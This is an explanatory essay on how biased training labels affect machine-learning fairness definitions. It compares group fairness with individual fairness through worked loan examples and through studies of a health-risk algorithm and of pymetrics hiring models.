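# Group fairness and individual fairness as tests for biased labels: what each can and cannot reveal

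## Wrong labels and the two kinds of fairness definition

Researchers who work on fairness in machine learning study whether statistical models treat people justly and how to measure this. Institutions use these models to help decide who gets a loan, which students to admit and which patients need extra care. In supervised learning, the usual method, a program learns from many past cases. Each case pairs a description of a person (income, debts, years in the same job) with a label, the answer the program should learn to give, such as "would repay". The program finds patterns that link descriptions to labels, and the finished model uses them to make predictions about new people.

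Researchers have not agreed on a definition of fairness for such a model. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (de Raaij, 2026), reports that dozens have been proposed in the past decade. The two main families are group fairness and individual fairness. Group fairness definitions compare a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, between named groups such as women and men. Individual fairness definitions require that two people who are alike for the purpose at hand get similar treatment.

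Both kinds of fairness definition are applied to data whose labels come from people and institutions that make mistakes. When the mistakes follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern. An auditor who checks the model against the same labels will count its repeated mistakes as correct.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much this matters. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use and deliberately damaged the training data, but not the test data, by removing members of a disadvantaged group or changing that group's positive labels to negative. Wrong labels mattered more than missing people, which reverses the usual emphasis in the field, and they did the most harm where other features in the data revealed group membership. The comparison depended on having an undamaged test set, which is rarely available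 outside an experiment.

### True labels and observed labels

The true label, Y, is the fact that a label should record, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease. The observed label, Ỹ, is what the dataset contains. Each equals 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative case. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a difference between the two a flip. Anyone who knew which labels had flipped could recover the true ones by flipping them back, but datasets don't record which labels those are.

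Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, which they call measurement error, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to labelling. A person who watches three hours of television a day might answer "two" in one survey and "four" in the next. Errors like these scatter around the truth and tend to cancel out over many answers. Chew and colleagues treat such scatter as only one source of labelling error. Another is the difficulty of the case, as when an image is too blurred for anyone to make out. A third is the annotator, who supplies the label. An annotator with no medical knowledge may mark a true claim about vitamin D as false, and make the same mistake on seeing it again.

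They looked for all of these in a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and had reviewed the answers two months later. Error rates varied most between items, less between annotators, and least between rounds, so the errors had a structure. The test counted an answer as wrong when it differed from the consensus, so it could not detect a mistake that all four annotators shared.

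For some tasks there may be no single true label. People can disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without any of them being mistaken, and Chew and colleagues allow each annotator a personal truth in such cases. Creditworthiness does have a true label in principle, since an applicant either would repay or would not, but a bank never finds out which is true of the applicants it turned away.

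Label bias differs from random error in that its mistakes follow a pattern. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) use "label noise" for any disagreement between observed and intended labels, and reserve "label bias" for systematic errors associated with a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol. They study images in which annotators trace an outline, for instance around a skin lesion. Some annotators draw tight outlines and others loose ones. Where the contrast is low, as it can be on certain skin tones, annotators often compensate by drawing the outline too wide or too narrow. Collecting more outlines from the same people will not fix these errors, because they do not average out.

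Institutions produce label bias too. Ceccon and colleagues note that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which tilts crime data against black Americans. Patients who get worse medical care go undiagnosed more often. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) points out that people of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, yet some US states have sent black men to prison on drug charges at twenty to fifty times the rate of white men. A model trained on prison records of drug offences would learn that difference.

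Some authors use "label bias" only for errors that fall on a disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues measure it as the share of that group's truly positive cases whose labels have been flipped to negative. In the wider sense, the term also covers errors that may be linked to one annotator or one kind of case.

### What the chance of a wrong label can depend on

Researchers sort label errors by what their probability depends on. Nagaraj and colleagues distinguish uniform, class-level, group-level and instance-level error. Crowdsourcing researchers also use a separate error rate for each annotator, as in Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model, which Chew and colleagues cite.

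| Kind of error | What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing about the case | A rapid Covid test that fails at a fixed rate |
| By class | The true label | Chest X-rays, if doctors misread one disease more often than another |
| By group | The true label and the person's group | A disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women |
| By annotator | Who supplies the label | A reviewer who lacks expertise or has a strong prior opinion |
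| By individual features | The true label and any features of the case | A photograph too blurred to read |

Papers use different names for the types of label error. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls uniform error "symmetric", error that depends on the class "class-conditional" and error that depends on an example's features "instance-dependent". *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes labels as noisy "completely at random", "at random" or "not at random". The term "at random" is easy to misread, because the error it describes depends on the true label.

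Most of these kinds of error are nested. Uniform error is error by class with the same rate for both classes, and error by class is error by group with the same rates for every group. Error by annotator is separate because it depends on who read the file when the dataset was made, which the dataset may not record.

For error by group, Wang and colleagues use two rates for each group g:

ε⁺(g) = Pr(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g)

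ε⁻(g) = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

Here Pr means "the probability that", the bar means "given that", and G is the person's group. So ε⁺(g) is the share of truly positive members who have a negative label, and ε⁻(g) is the share of truly negative members who have a positive one. Together they fix how far the errors shift a group's base rate, the share of its members whose label is positive. If the true base rate is b, the observed base rate is

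b × (1 − ε⁺) + (1 − b) × ε⁻

If 10% of labels are wrong at random in a group of 100 people, 50 of whom are truly positive, then on average five positives are labeled negative and five negatives are labeled positive, so the base rate stays at 50%. If only 20 are truly positive, on average two positives are labeled negative and eight negatives are labeled positive, so the base rate rises to 26%. Uniform error can therefore distort a base rate, but it has the same expected effect on any two groups with the same true base rate. If the error rate differs by group, the labels can show different base rates for those two groups.

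A group's error rate is an average. Wang and colleagues assume that everyone in a group with the same true label is equally likely to be mislabelled. If the errors occur only in one neighbourhood, the group's rate combines people at high risk with people at no risk.

### Group fairness: which definitions use labels

Let Ŷ be the model's decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and let the two groups be P and Q. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

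Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = P) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = Q)

No label appears in the formula. An auditor can check it without knowing whether a single applicant was creditworthy.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that do use labels. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the model accepts:

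Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = P) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = Q)

For loans, this means that people who would pay the money back have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. It demands nothing about people who would default. Equalized odds covers them as well, by adding the same equation for false positive rates, the shares of truly negative people whom the model accepts:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = P) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = Q)

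Calibration also uses labels, but it concerns the score behind the decision. Many models first produce a score R, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and accept everyone above some threshold. Calibration requires that among people with the same score the same share turn out positive in every group. For every score r,

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = P) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = Q)

A stricter version, which de Raaij uses, also requires the score to match the repayment rate, so that 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 would repay.

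A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. De Raaij imagines two groups, each with two qualified and two unqualified people, and a classifier that judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other wrongly. The classifier accepts half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But equalized odds fails, because the true positive rate is 100% in one group and zero in the other.

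Calibrated estimates can also lead to decisions that violate equalized odds. In another of de Raaij's examples, a lender correctly estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and accepts anyone with at least a 75% chance. The chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in one group and from 50% to 100% in the other. Among people who would have repaid, the lender rejects about 56% in the first group and about 42% in the second.

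Y is the true label in every formula that contains it. Analysts who have only the observed label use Ỹ instead. Wang and colleagues write the two versions with different symbols because the true positive rate among creditworthy people is a different quantity from the rate among people whose label is positive.

### Individual fairness and the consistency score

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from a similarity measure d, a rule that gives any two people x and y a distance for the task at hand: zero or close to it if they are alike, close to one if they are very different. The model M gives each person a probability of each outcome. For every pair of people, the distance between their outcomes may not exceed the distance between the people:

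D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It can be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. When the only outcomes are acceptance and refusal, this distance is the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has an 80% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 70% and 90%. If they are at distance 1, the condition allows any difference between their chances.

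The definition relies on probabilities because a model that gives only a firm yes or no has to draw a line somewhere, and two nearly identical people may fall on opposite sides of it. Probabilities can change gradually from one person to the next. Giving everyone the same probability also satisfies the definition but is useless to a lender, so Dwork and colleagues look for the model with the smallest loss among those that satisfy it.

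The condition contains no label. What it requires depends on the similarity metric d, which Dwork and colleagues say would ideally capture the truth about who is similar to whom. Labels can still affect the condition if someone builds d from them.

A single number often stands in for the full condition in practice. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced it as a measure of consistency. For each person, one finds the k most similar people, averages their outcomes, and takes the gap between that average and the person's own outcome. The score is 1 minus the average gap over all n people. In the form that AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, gives in its documentation, this is

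consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

where ŷᵢ is the outcome of person i and j runs over that person's k nearest neighbours. The toolkit uses five neighbours unless the user chooses otherwise. Suppose the model accepts an applicant and three of that applicant's five neighbours. The neighbours' average is 0.6 and the gap is 0.4. A score of 1 means that no one's outcome differs from those of the neighbours.

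The score is weaker than the condition of Dwork and colleagues, which has to hold for every pair of people. The score is an average, so it stays close to 1 even when there are a few gross violations among thousands of people. It also uses the nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

### Testing predictions and testing labels

The same formulas work on the labels themselves. With Ỹ in place of Ŷ, demographic parity compares observed base rates, and the consistency score measures how often similar people received the same label. AIF360 computes both from a dataset, without a trained model. The Lipschitz condition also applies if M(x) is the chance that an annotator would give person x a positive label. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes a way to combine crowd workers' judgements so that the resulting labels come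 closer to demographic parity.

Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are harder to apply to labels. Each compares a judgement with the truth, so an audit of the observed labels needs at least some true labels. The true positive rate of the labels in group g is then the share of truly positive members whom the annotators marked positive, or 1 − ε⁺(g). Calibration requires that positive labels be correct equally often in every group, and that negative labels also be correct equally often in every group.

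### An example: 200 loan applications

Suppose a lender holds 200 past applications, 100 from group P and 100 from group Q. In each group, 50 applicants are creditworthy and 50 are not, so the true base rate is 50% in both. Reviewers read the files and correctly labelled all 100 applicants who are not creditworthy, but they wrongly labelled 20 of the 100 creditworthy applicants as not creditworthy. The three cases below differ in who those 20 applicants are and who made the mistakes.

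In case 1, all 20 belong to Q. They live in one district, where only members of Q live, and every reviewer makes the same error about them.

In case 2, one careless reviewer made all the labeling errors. This reviewer saw 20 creditworthy files from each group and mislabeled 10 from each at random.

In case 3, two reviewers are at fault, and each saw 20 creditworthy files from each group. One wronged 10 members of P and none of Q, and the other did the reverse.

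The errors in case 1 thus follow the group and, more exactly, the district. In case 2 they follow the reviewer, and in case 3 they follow the combination of reviewer and group. Subtracting the wronged applicants from the 50 creditworthy ones in each group gives the observed base rates:

| Case | Wronged in P | Wronged in Q | Observed base rate, P | Observed base rate, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 50% | 30% |
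| 2 | 10 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 40% | 40% |

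## The case for comparing groups

Nobody could find the 20 wronged applicants in case 1 by rereading their files. Every reviewer makes the same error about them, so a second review would repeat it, and if the lender turned them away, it never saw whether they would have repaid. But counting the labels shows that 50% of group P and only 30% of group Q have positive labels.

The main argument for group fairness is that comparing groups can reveal bias that is hard to see in individual labels. Label bias tends to come from social patterns such as uneven policing, which push many labels in the same direction. Each label may look reasonable by itself, but together the errors change how often a group receives a given label, which is easy to measure. A gap between groups does not prove that the labels are wrong, since the groups may really differ, but it gives an investigator a reason to look further.

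### What an auditor needs

Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so wrong labels cannot distort the check. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe how a team at Facebook tested the company's systems. They warn that equalized odds and calibration both treat the measured labels as the truth. They add that many papers on fairness acknowledge that labels might be biased, but few measure the bias.

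Group definitions also require few assumptions about the people involved. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) count this as the main attraction of group definitions, because an auditor can check them without a theory of who deserves what, which individual definitions seem to need. The auditor can also be an outsider. In their model, the auditor sees each person's protected attributes (such as race and sex), the decision and, for measures that need it, the label. The rest of the file can stay secret, so the audit would still work for a credit company that might be using consumer data the auditor has never heard of.

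A sample of cases is enough, and American employment law sets out how to judge one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the test in two parts. First, the ratio of the two rates must be below 0.8, which is why people call it the four-fifths rule. Second, the gap must be too large to put down to chance, meaning that the size of z is at least 1.96 in

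z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together.

Suppose the 200 files of case 1 were job applications and the employer accepted everyone with a positive label. The ratio would be 30/50, or 0.6, and z would be about 2.9, so the employer would fail both parts. With only ten applicants in each group and the same rates, z would be about 0.9, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

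The legal test does not depend on labels either. Bommasani and colleagues explain that evidence of a gap between groups can be enough to open an investigation, and nobody has to show first that the rejected applicants were qualified. The gap alone does not make the employer's conduct illegal. This legal route has become less certain in the United States because a 2025 executive order put the theory of liability for unequal outcomes under scrutiny, and the order's effect on enforcement was still unclear when they wrote.

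### A health score that was fair on cost and unfair on need

The best-known case of label bias found by comparing groups comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

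The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The health system automatically put forward for the programme patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

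The true label here was the patient's need for care. The observed label was cost, because the developers had trained the software to predict spending on each patient's care. Insurers record costs carefully, so a search for individual errors in those figures would have missed the problem, which was the use of spending as a measure of illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same risk score. If the score measured need equally well for both, the two groups should have been equally ill on average at every score r:

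E[H | R = r, Black] = E[H | R = r, white]

E means the average, H is a measure of health and R is the score. This is the calibration condition with an average in place of a probability.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. But this count includes only diagnosed conditions, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

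The same comparison using cost found only small differences between Black and white patients with similar scores. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who had only cost data, the label the software was trained on, would have found little to object to.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles to care, including transport, jobs, child care and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Because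 of this spending gap, software that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were roughly 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. An auditor who checked only demographic parity, by comparing acceptance rates, could have wrongly concluded that the software favoured them. The group comparison worked here because the hospital's medical records supplied a second measure of need, which showed that Black patients should have qualified even more often.

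### Who would have got help under a better label

To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software can know in advance. A second experiment gives a more practical figure. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different label, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

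| Label used in training | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. Bakalar and colleagues cite this as a case where fairness and efficiency did not conflict as they usually do, since a programme meant for sick patients works better when it finds them.

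Doctors could use their own judgement about which patients to enrol, but this had done little to correct the scores. Of the people who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers had no contact with the software's manufacturer until they had finished the analysis. The manufacturer then repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

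Eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on the findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, and the study did not name the product. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since then in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) argues that hospitals are still adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unequal treatment, while federal requirements are narrowing. Runquist advises hospital leaders, among other steps, to audit tools for equity before buying them, demand transparency from vendors and make disparities visible. Runquist also notes that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

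### What broad averages hide

Someone has to choose which groups to compare, and an average over a large group can hide what happens to a smaller group within it. Suppose a lender has 400 applications, 100 each from black women, black men, white women and white men, and half of the applicants in each group are creditworthy. Reviewers give negative labels to 20 of the creditworthy black women and 20 of the creditworthy white men, and label everyone else correctly.

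| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 100 positive | 30 of 100 positive | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White | 30 of 100 positive | 50 of 100 positive | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

An auditor who compares black applicants with white applicants, or men with women, finds no gap. The gap of 20 percentage points appears only when the auditor compares combinations of race and sex. Kearns and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model accepts all black men and all white women and nobody else. They call this problem fairness gerrymandering.

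Kearns and colleagues also found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which reviews later experiments, reports that several common methods for making models fairer often equalise rates for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

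Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling can also hide gaps by mixing different decisions together. They studied pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for many employers, and obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random people from its database as negative ones. The label therefore recorded who held the job, which is only a stand-in for who would do it well. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest further.

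Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the rate for white applicants is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and the company's researchers had reported the same finding. But the legal guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions one by one, 10.6% of them failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed the test for them.

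The pooled figures looked better because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaged together, the two patterns can look like equal treatment. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions that failed had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

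These figures may be too low. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did. They also corrected for the number of tests, since hundreds of comparisons will produce some large gaps by chance. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions failed for Black applicants. The researchers had no independent measure of how good any applicant was, so they could not compare the scores with a second measure of merit, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The study therefore shows that selection was unequal, but not how much of the inequality came from bad labels.

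Auditors may still be pooling data. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires bias audits of hiring software, and Bommasani and colleagues report that the worked example in the city's guidance appears to combine data from different positions and even different employers.

The pymetrics data also showed a harm that comparing finer groups would not necessarily reveal. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. Chance alone would leave some applicants with no recommendations, but the rate was higher than it would have been if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, total rejection was about as common as it would be if decisions were independent. The additional people rejected everywhere in the pymetrics data need not share a race or a sex.

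### Checking many subgroups at once

Defenders of the group view accept the point about averages and answer it by comparing more groups. Kearns and colleagues propose a version of demographic parity that covers a large collection of overlapping subgroups. For every subgroup g in the collection, it requires

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, β(g) is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance that the auditor chooses. If the lender in the table above accepts everyone with a positive label, the value for women as a whole is zero. Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their rate is 10 points below the overall 40%, so their value is 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would catch the problem.

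Weighting subgroups by size gives very small ones little protection. At the same tolerance, a lender could reject every member of a subgroup that made up 1% of applicants, since 0.01 × 0.40 is 0.004. Kearns and colleagues defend some allowance of this kind because a handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate. An auditor also cannot demand equal rates for every conceivable subgroup, because any model that makes mistakes would be unfair to a subgroup defined afterwards as the people it got wrong.

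Between those limits there can still be many subgroups to check. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d, so ten attributes give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to d, which is manageable, but searching the subgroups is harder. If a subgroup has an unusual acceptance rate, knowing who belongs to it helps to predict the model's decisions. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is therefore much the same task as finding a rule that predicts decisions from protected attributes, and Kearns and colleagues prove that the two are equally hard. No efficient method is likely to succeed on every dataset. In practice, ordinary learning methods often find good rules, and an auditor can use them to find subgroups.

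They also turned this into a way of training models. One program, the Learner, searches for an accurate model, while another, the Auditor, searches for the subgroup that the current model treats worst. The Learner then adjusts the model, and the two programs repeat these steps until the Auditor finds no serious violation. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the method brought false positive rates close together across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes, and the models still made useful predictions.

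### Calibration for every subgroup

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, applied the same idea to calibration. They were concerned that a model can be calibrated on a broad group while ignoring differences within it. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the other 80 each have a 15% chance. The average is 30%, so a model that gives all 100 people a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for the group. But a lender who requires a score of 0.5 will reject all of them, including the 20 who are likely to repay. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls this algorithmic stereotyping.

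Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a model to be calibrated on every subgroup in a large collection C. Write p*ᵢ for the true probability that person i will repay. For each subgroup S in C and each score v, take the members of S who received the score v. Their average p* must lie within a small margin α of v:

| v − E[p*ᵢ | i in S, score of i = v] | ≤ α

The formal definition makes an exception for small sets of people. If a simple rule, such as "five years in the same job and no missed payments", picks out the 20 good risks, and C includes that subgroup, the model can no longer give them 0.3.

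Nobody can observe p*, so the training method works from outcomes. It starts with rough predictions, looks for a subgroup and a score at which predictions and outcomes disagree on average, corrects those predictions and repeats. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this ends with a multicalibrated model, and that one can adjust an existing model this way without making it less accurate overall. Like Kearns and colleagues' audit, the search for subgroups is hard in the worst case. Training also gets much harder as the number of possible labels grows. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* finds full multicalibration practically infeasible with more than a few labels, though loan repayment has only two.

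Hébert-Johnson and colleagues strengthen calibration because they doubt that unequal error rates are always a sign of unfair treatment. They imagine a forecaster who predicts rain a year ahead, with a probability of 0.8 for each of ten days in one city and 0.2 for each of ten days in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could ask, yet the sunny days in the first city had a much higher forecast of rain than those in the second. On this view, an institution can fairly be expected to provide only the accuracy that its data allowed, for every subgroup that it could have identified from that data.

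### The district in case 1

Multicalibration protects people from a model that ignores differences in the data. The wronged applicants in case 1 have the opposite problem, because the data show a difference that does not exist in reality. Suppose that 40 of the 100 applicants from group Q live in the district and 20 of those 40 are creditworthy. Reviewers gave all 20 a negative label, so no one in the district has a positive one. In the rest of Q, 30 of 60 applicants have positive labels, all of them correct.

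We can compare two models trained on these labels. The first is calibrated on P and Q and gives everyone in a group the same score. The second is calibrated on the district as well as on P and Q.

| Applicants | Truly creditworthy | Labelled creditworthy | Score from the first model | Score from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group Q, outside the district | 50% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
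| Group Q, in the district | 50% | 0% | 0.3 | 0 |

The second model is better for the other 60 people in Q, whom it treats correctly. But it is worse than the cruder model for people in the district, because it reproduces the reviewers' error exactly. A model that gave them the correct score of 0.5 would fail the audit, because the auditor would compare that score with labels that are all negative. Adding more subgroups would not help. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state explicitly that their method addresses discrimination introduced while learning from data, and that biased data are a separate problem.

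Subgroup parity is better at detecting the problem because it compares acceptance rates without using the labels. If the lender accepts everyone with a positive label, the overall acceptance rate is 40% and the district's is zero. The district holds a fifth of the applicants, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, well above the 0.05 for Q as a whole. The audit would identify the district, provided that the auditor had included districts alongside race and sex.

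It would not tell the lender whether people in the district really are bad risks. The lender would need evidence from outside its own labels, such as repayment records from another bank that had lent there. Obermeyer and colleagues had such evidence in their patients' medical records. If the manufacturer had kept cost as the label and calibrated the software on ever smaller subgroups of Black patients, the software would have predicted more precisely how little the health system was going to spend on them.

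## The case for comparing individuals

In case 2 of the loan example, groups P and Q have the same observed base rate, 40%, so an auditor who compares them finds nothing wrong. Yet 20 creditworthy people have a negative label because a careless reviewer read their files. They can still object that applicants just like them got a positive label, even though the other group fared just as badly.

The principle behind this complaint is Aristotle's maxim that similar people should get similar treatment. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, note that non-discrimination law centres on it. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, criticises individual fairness but sets out its supporters' arguments. Supporters argue that fairness is about how an institution treats each person, so a rule that equalises group averages does not guarantee fair treatment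 for any particular member. They also argue that comparing individuals exposes forms of discrimination that comparing groups misses.

Fleisher imagines two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the college considers wealth irrelevant, so the similarity measure puts the two 0.01 apart. A model trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 90% chance of admission and the other a 70% chance. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the Lipschitz condition allows.

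Such a violation is easy to document. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should leave a finite amount of evidence. Here that is two files and two probabilities, which the poorer applicant could take to the college or to a court without knowing how the model treated anyone else. A single pair of applicants could not prove a violation of demographic parity, which compares rates between groups.

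American law supports part of the argument. Connecticut's welfare department required applicants for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written test, then chose among those who passed. It appointed 11 black applicants and 35 white ones. According to the Cato Institute, these were 22.9% of the black applicants and 13.5% of the white ones. Teal, who had failed the test, sued. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a favourable "bottom line" for the group did not defeat the claims of individual black applicants. The statute protects each person's chance to compete, and the state had violated it unless it could show that the test was not an arbitrary barrier.

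The ruling in *Connecticut v. Teal* does not go as far as individual fairness, because the plaintiffs still had to show that the test had a disparate impact by comparing how black and white applicants did on it. Four of the nine justices thought the ruling already went too far. Powell wrote in dissent that the majority had blurred the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

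### Equal rates, wrong people

Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which demographic parity holds but individuals are plainly treated unfairly. They call one of them the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that a lender has 50 loans to give and that two groups, P and Q, each have 100 applicants, half of them creditworthy. The lender gives 25 loans to creditworthy members of P and 25 to members of Q who cannot repay, so the acceptance rate is 25% in both groups. The borrowers from Q then default, and the lender has a record that seems to justify refusing Q in future. The harm lay in the choice of borrowers, and every label in the record is correct, so an auditor who searched it for wrong labels would find none.

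The lender need not intend this. Dwork and colleagues point out that a company that picks members of a group at random, instead of choosing the qualified ones, accidentally builds a bad record for the group. They also describe a variant in hiring, where some firms under audit interview enough minority candidates to satisfy the auditors but take less care to invite the best ones.

An organisation can also choose the wrong people because it knows too little about them. In another of the examples, one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering, while the rest of society steers its own towards finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for economics graduates everywhere will miss the best people from that culture, even while hiring equal shares from both populations.

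In the remaining example, a company shows an advertisement to the same share of two groups. It picks people who are likely to be interested from the first group and people who are very unlikely to be interested from the second. Nearly everyone who responds therefore belongs to the first group.

The lender with the 50 loans would fail a test of equal opportunity, since its true positive rate is 50% in P and zero in Q. These objections are therefore strongest against demographic parity. But an auditor who switches to equal opportunity to avoid them has to trust the labels again. The lender also fails a test of individual fairness, which uses no labels, provided that the similarity measure puts creditworthy members of P close to creditworthy members of Q.

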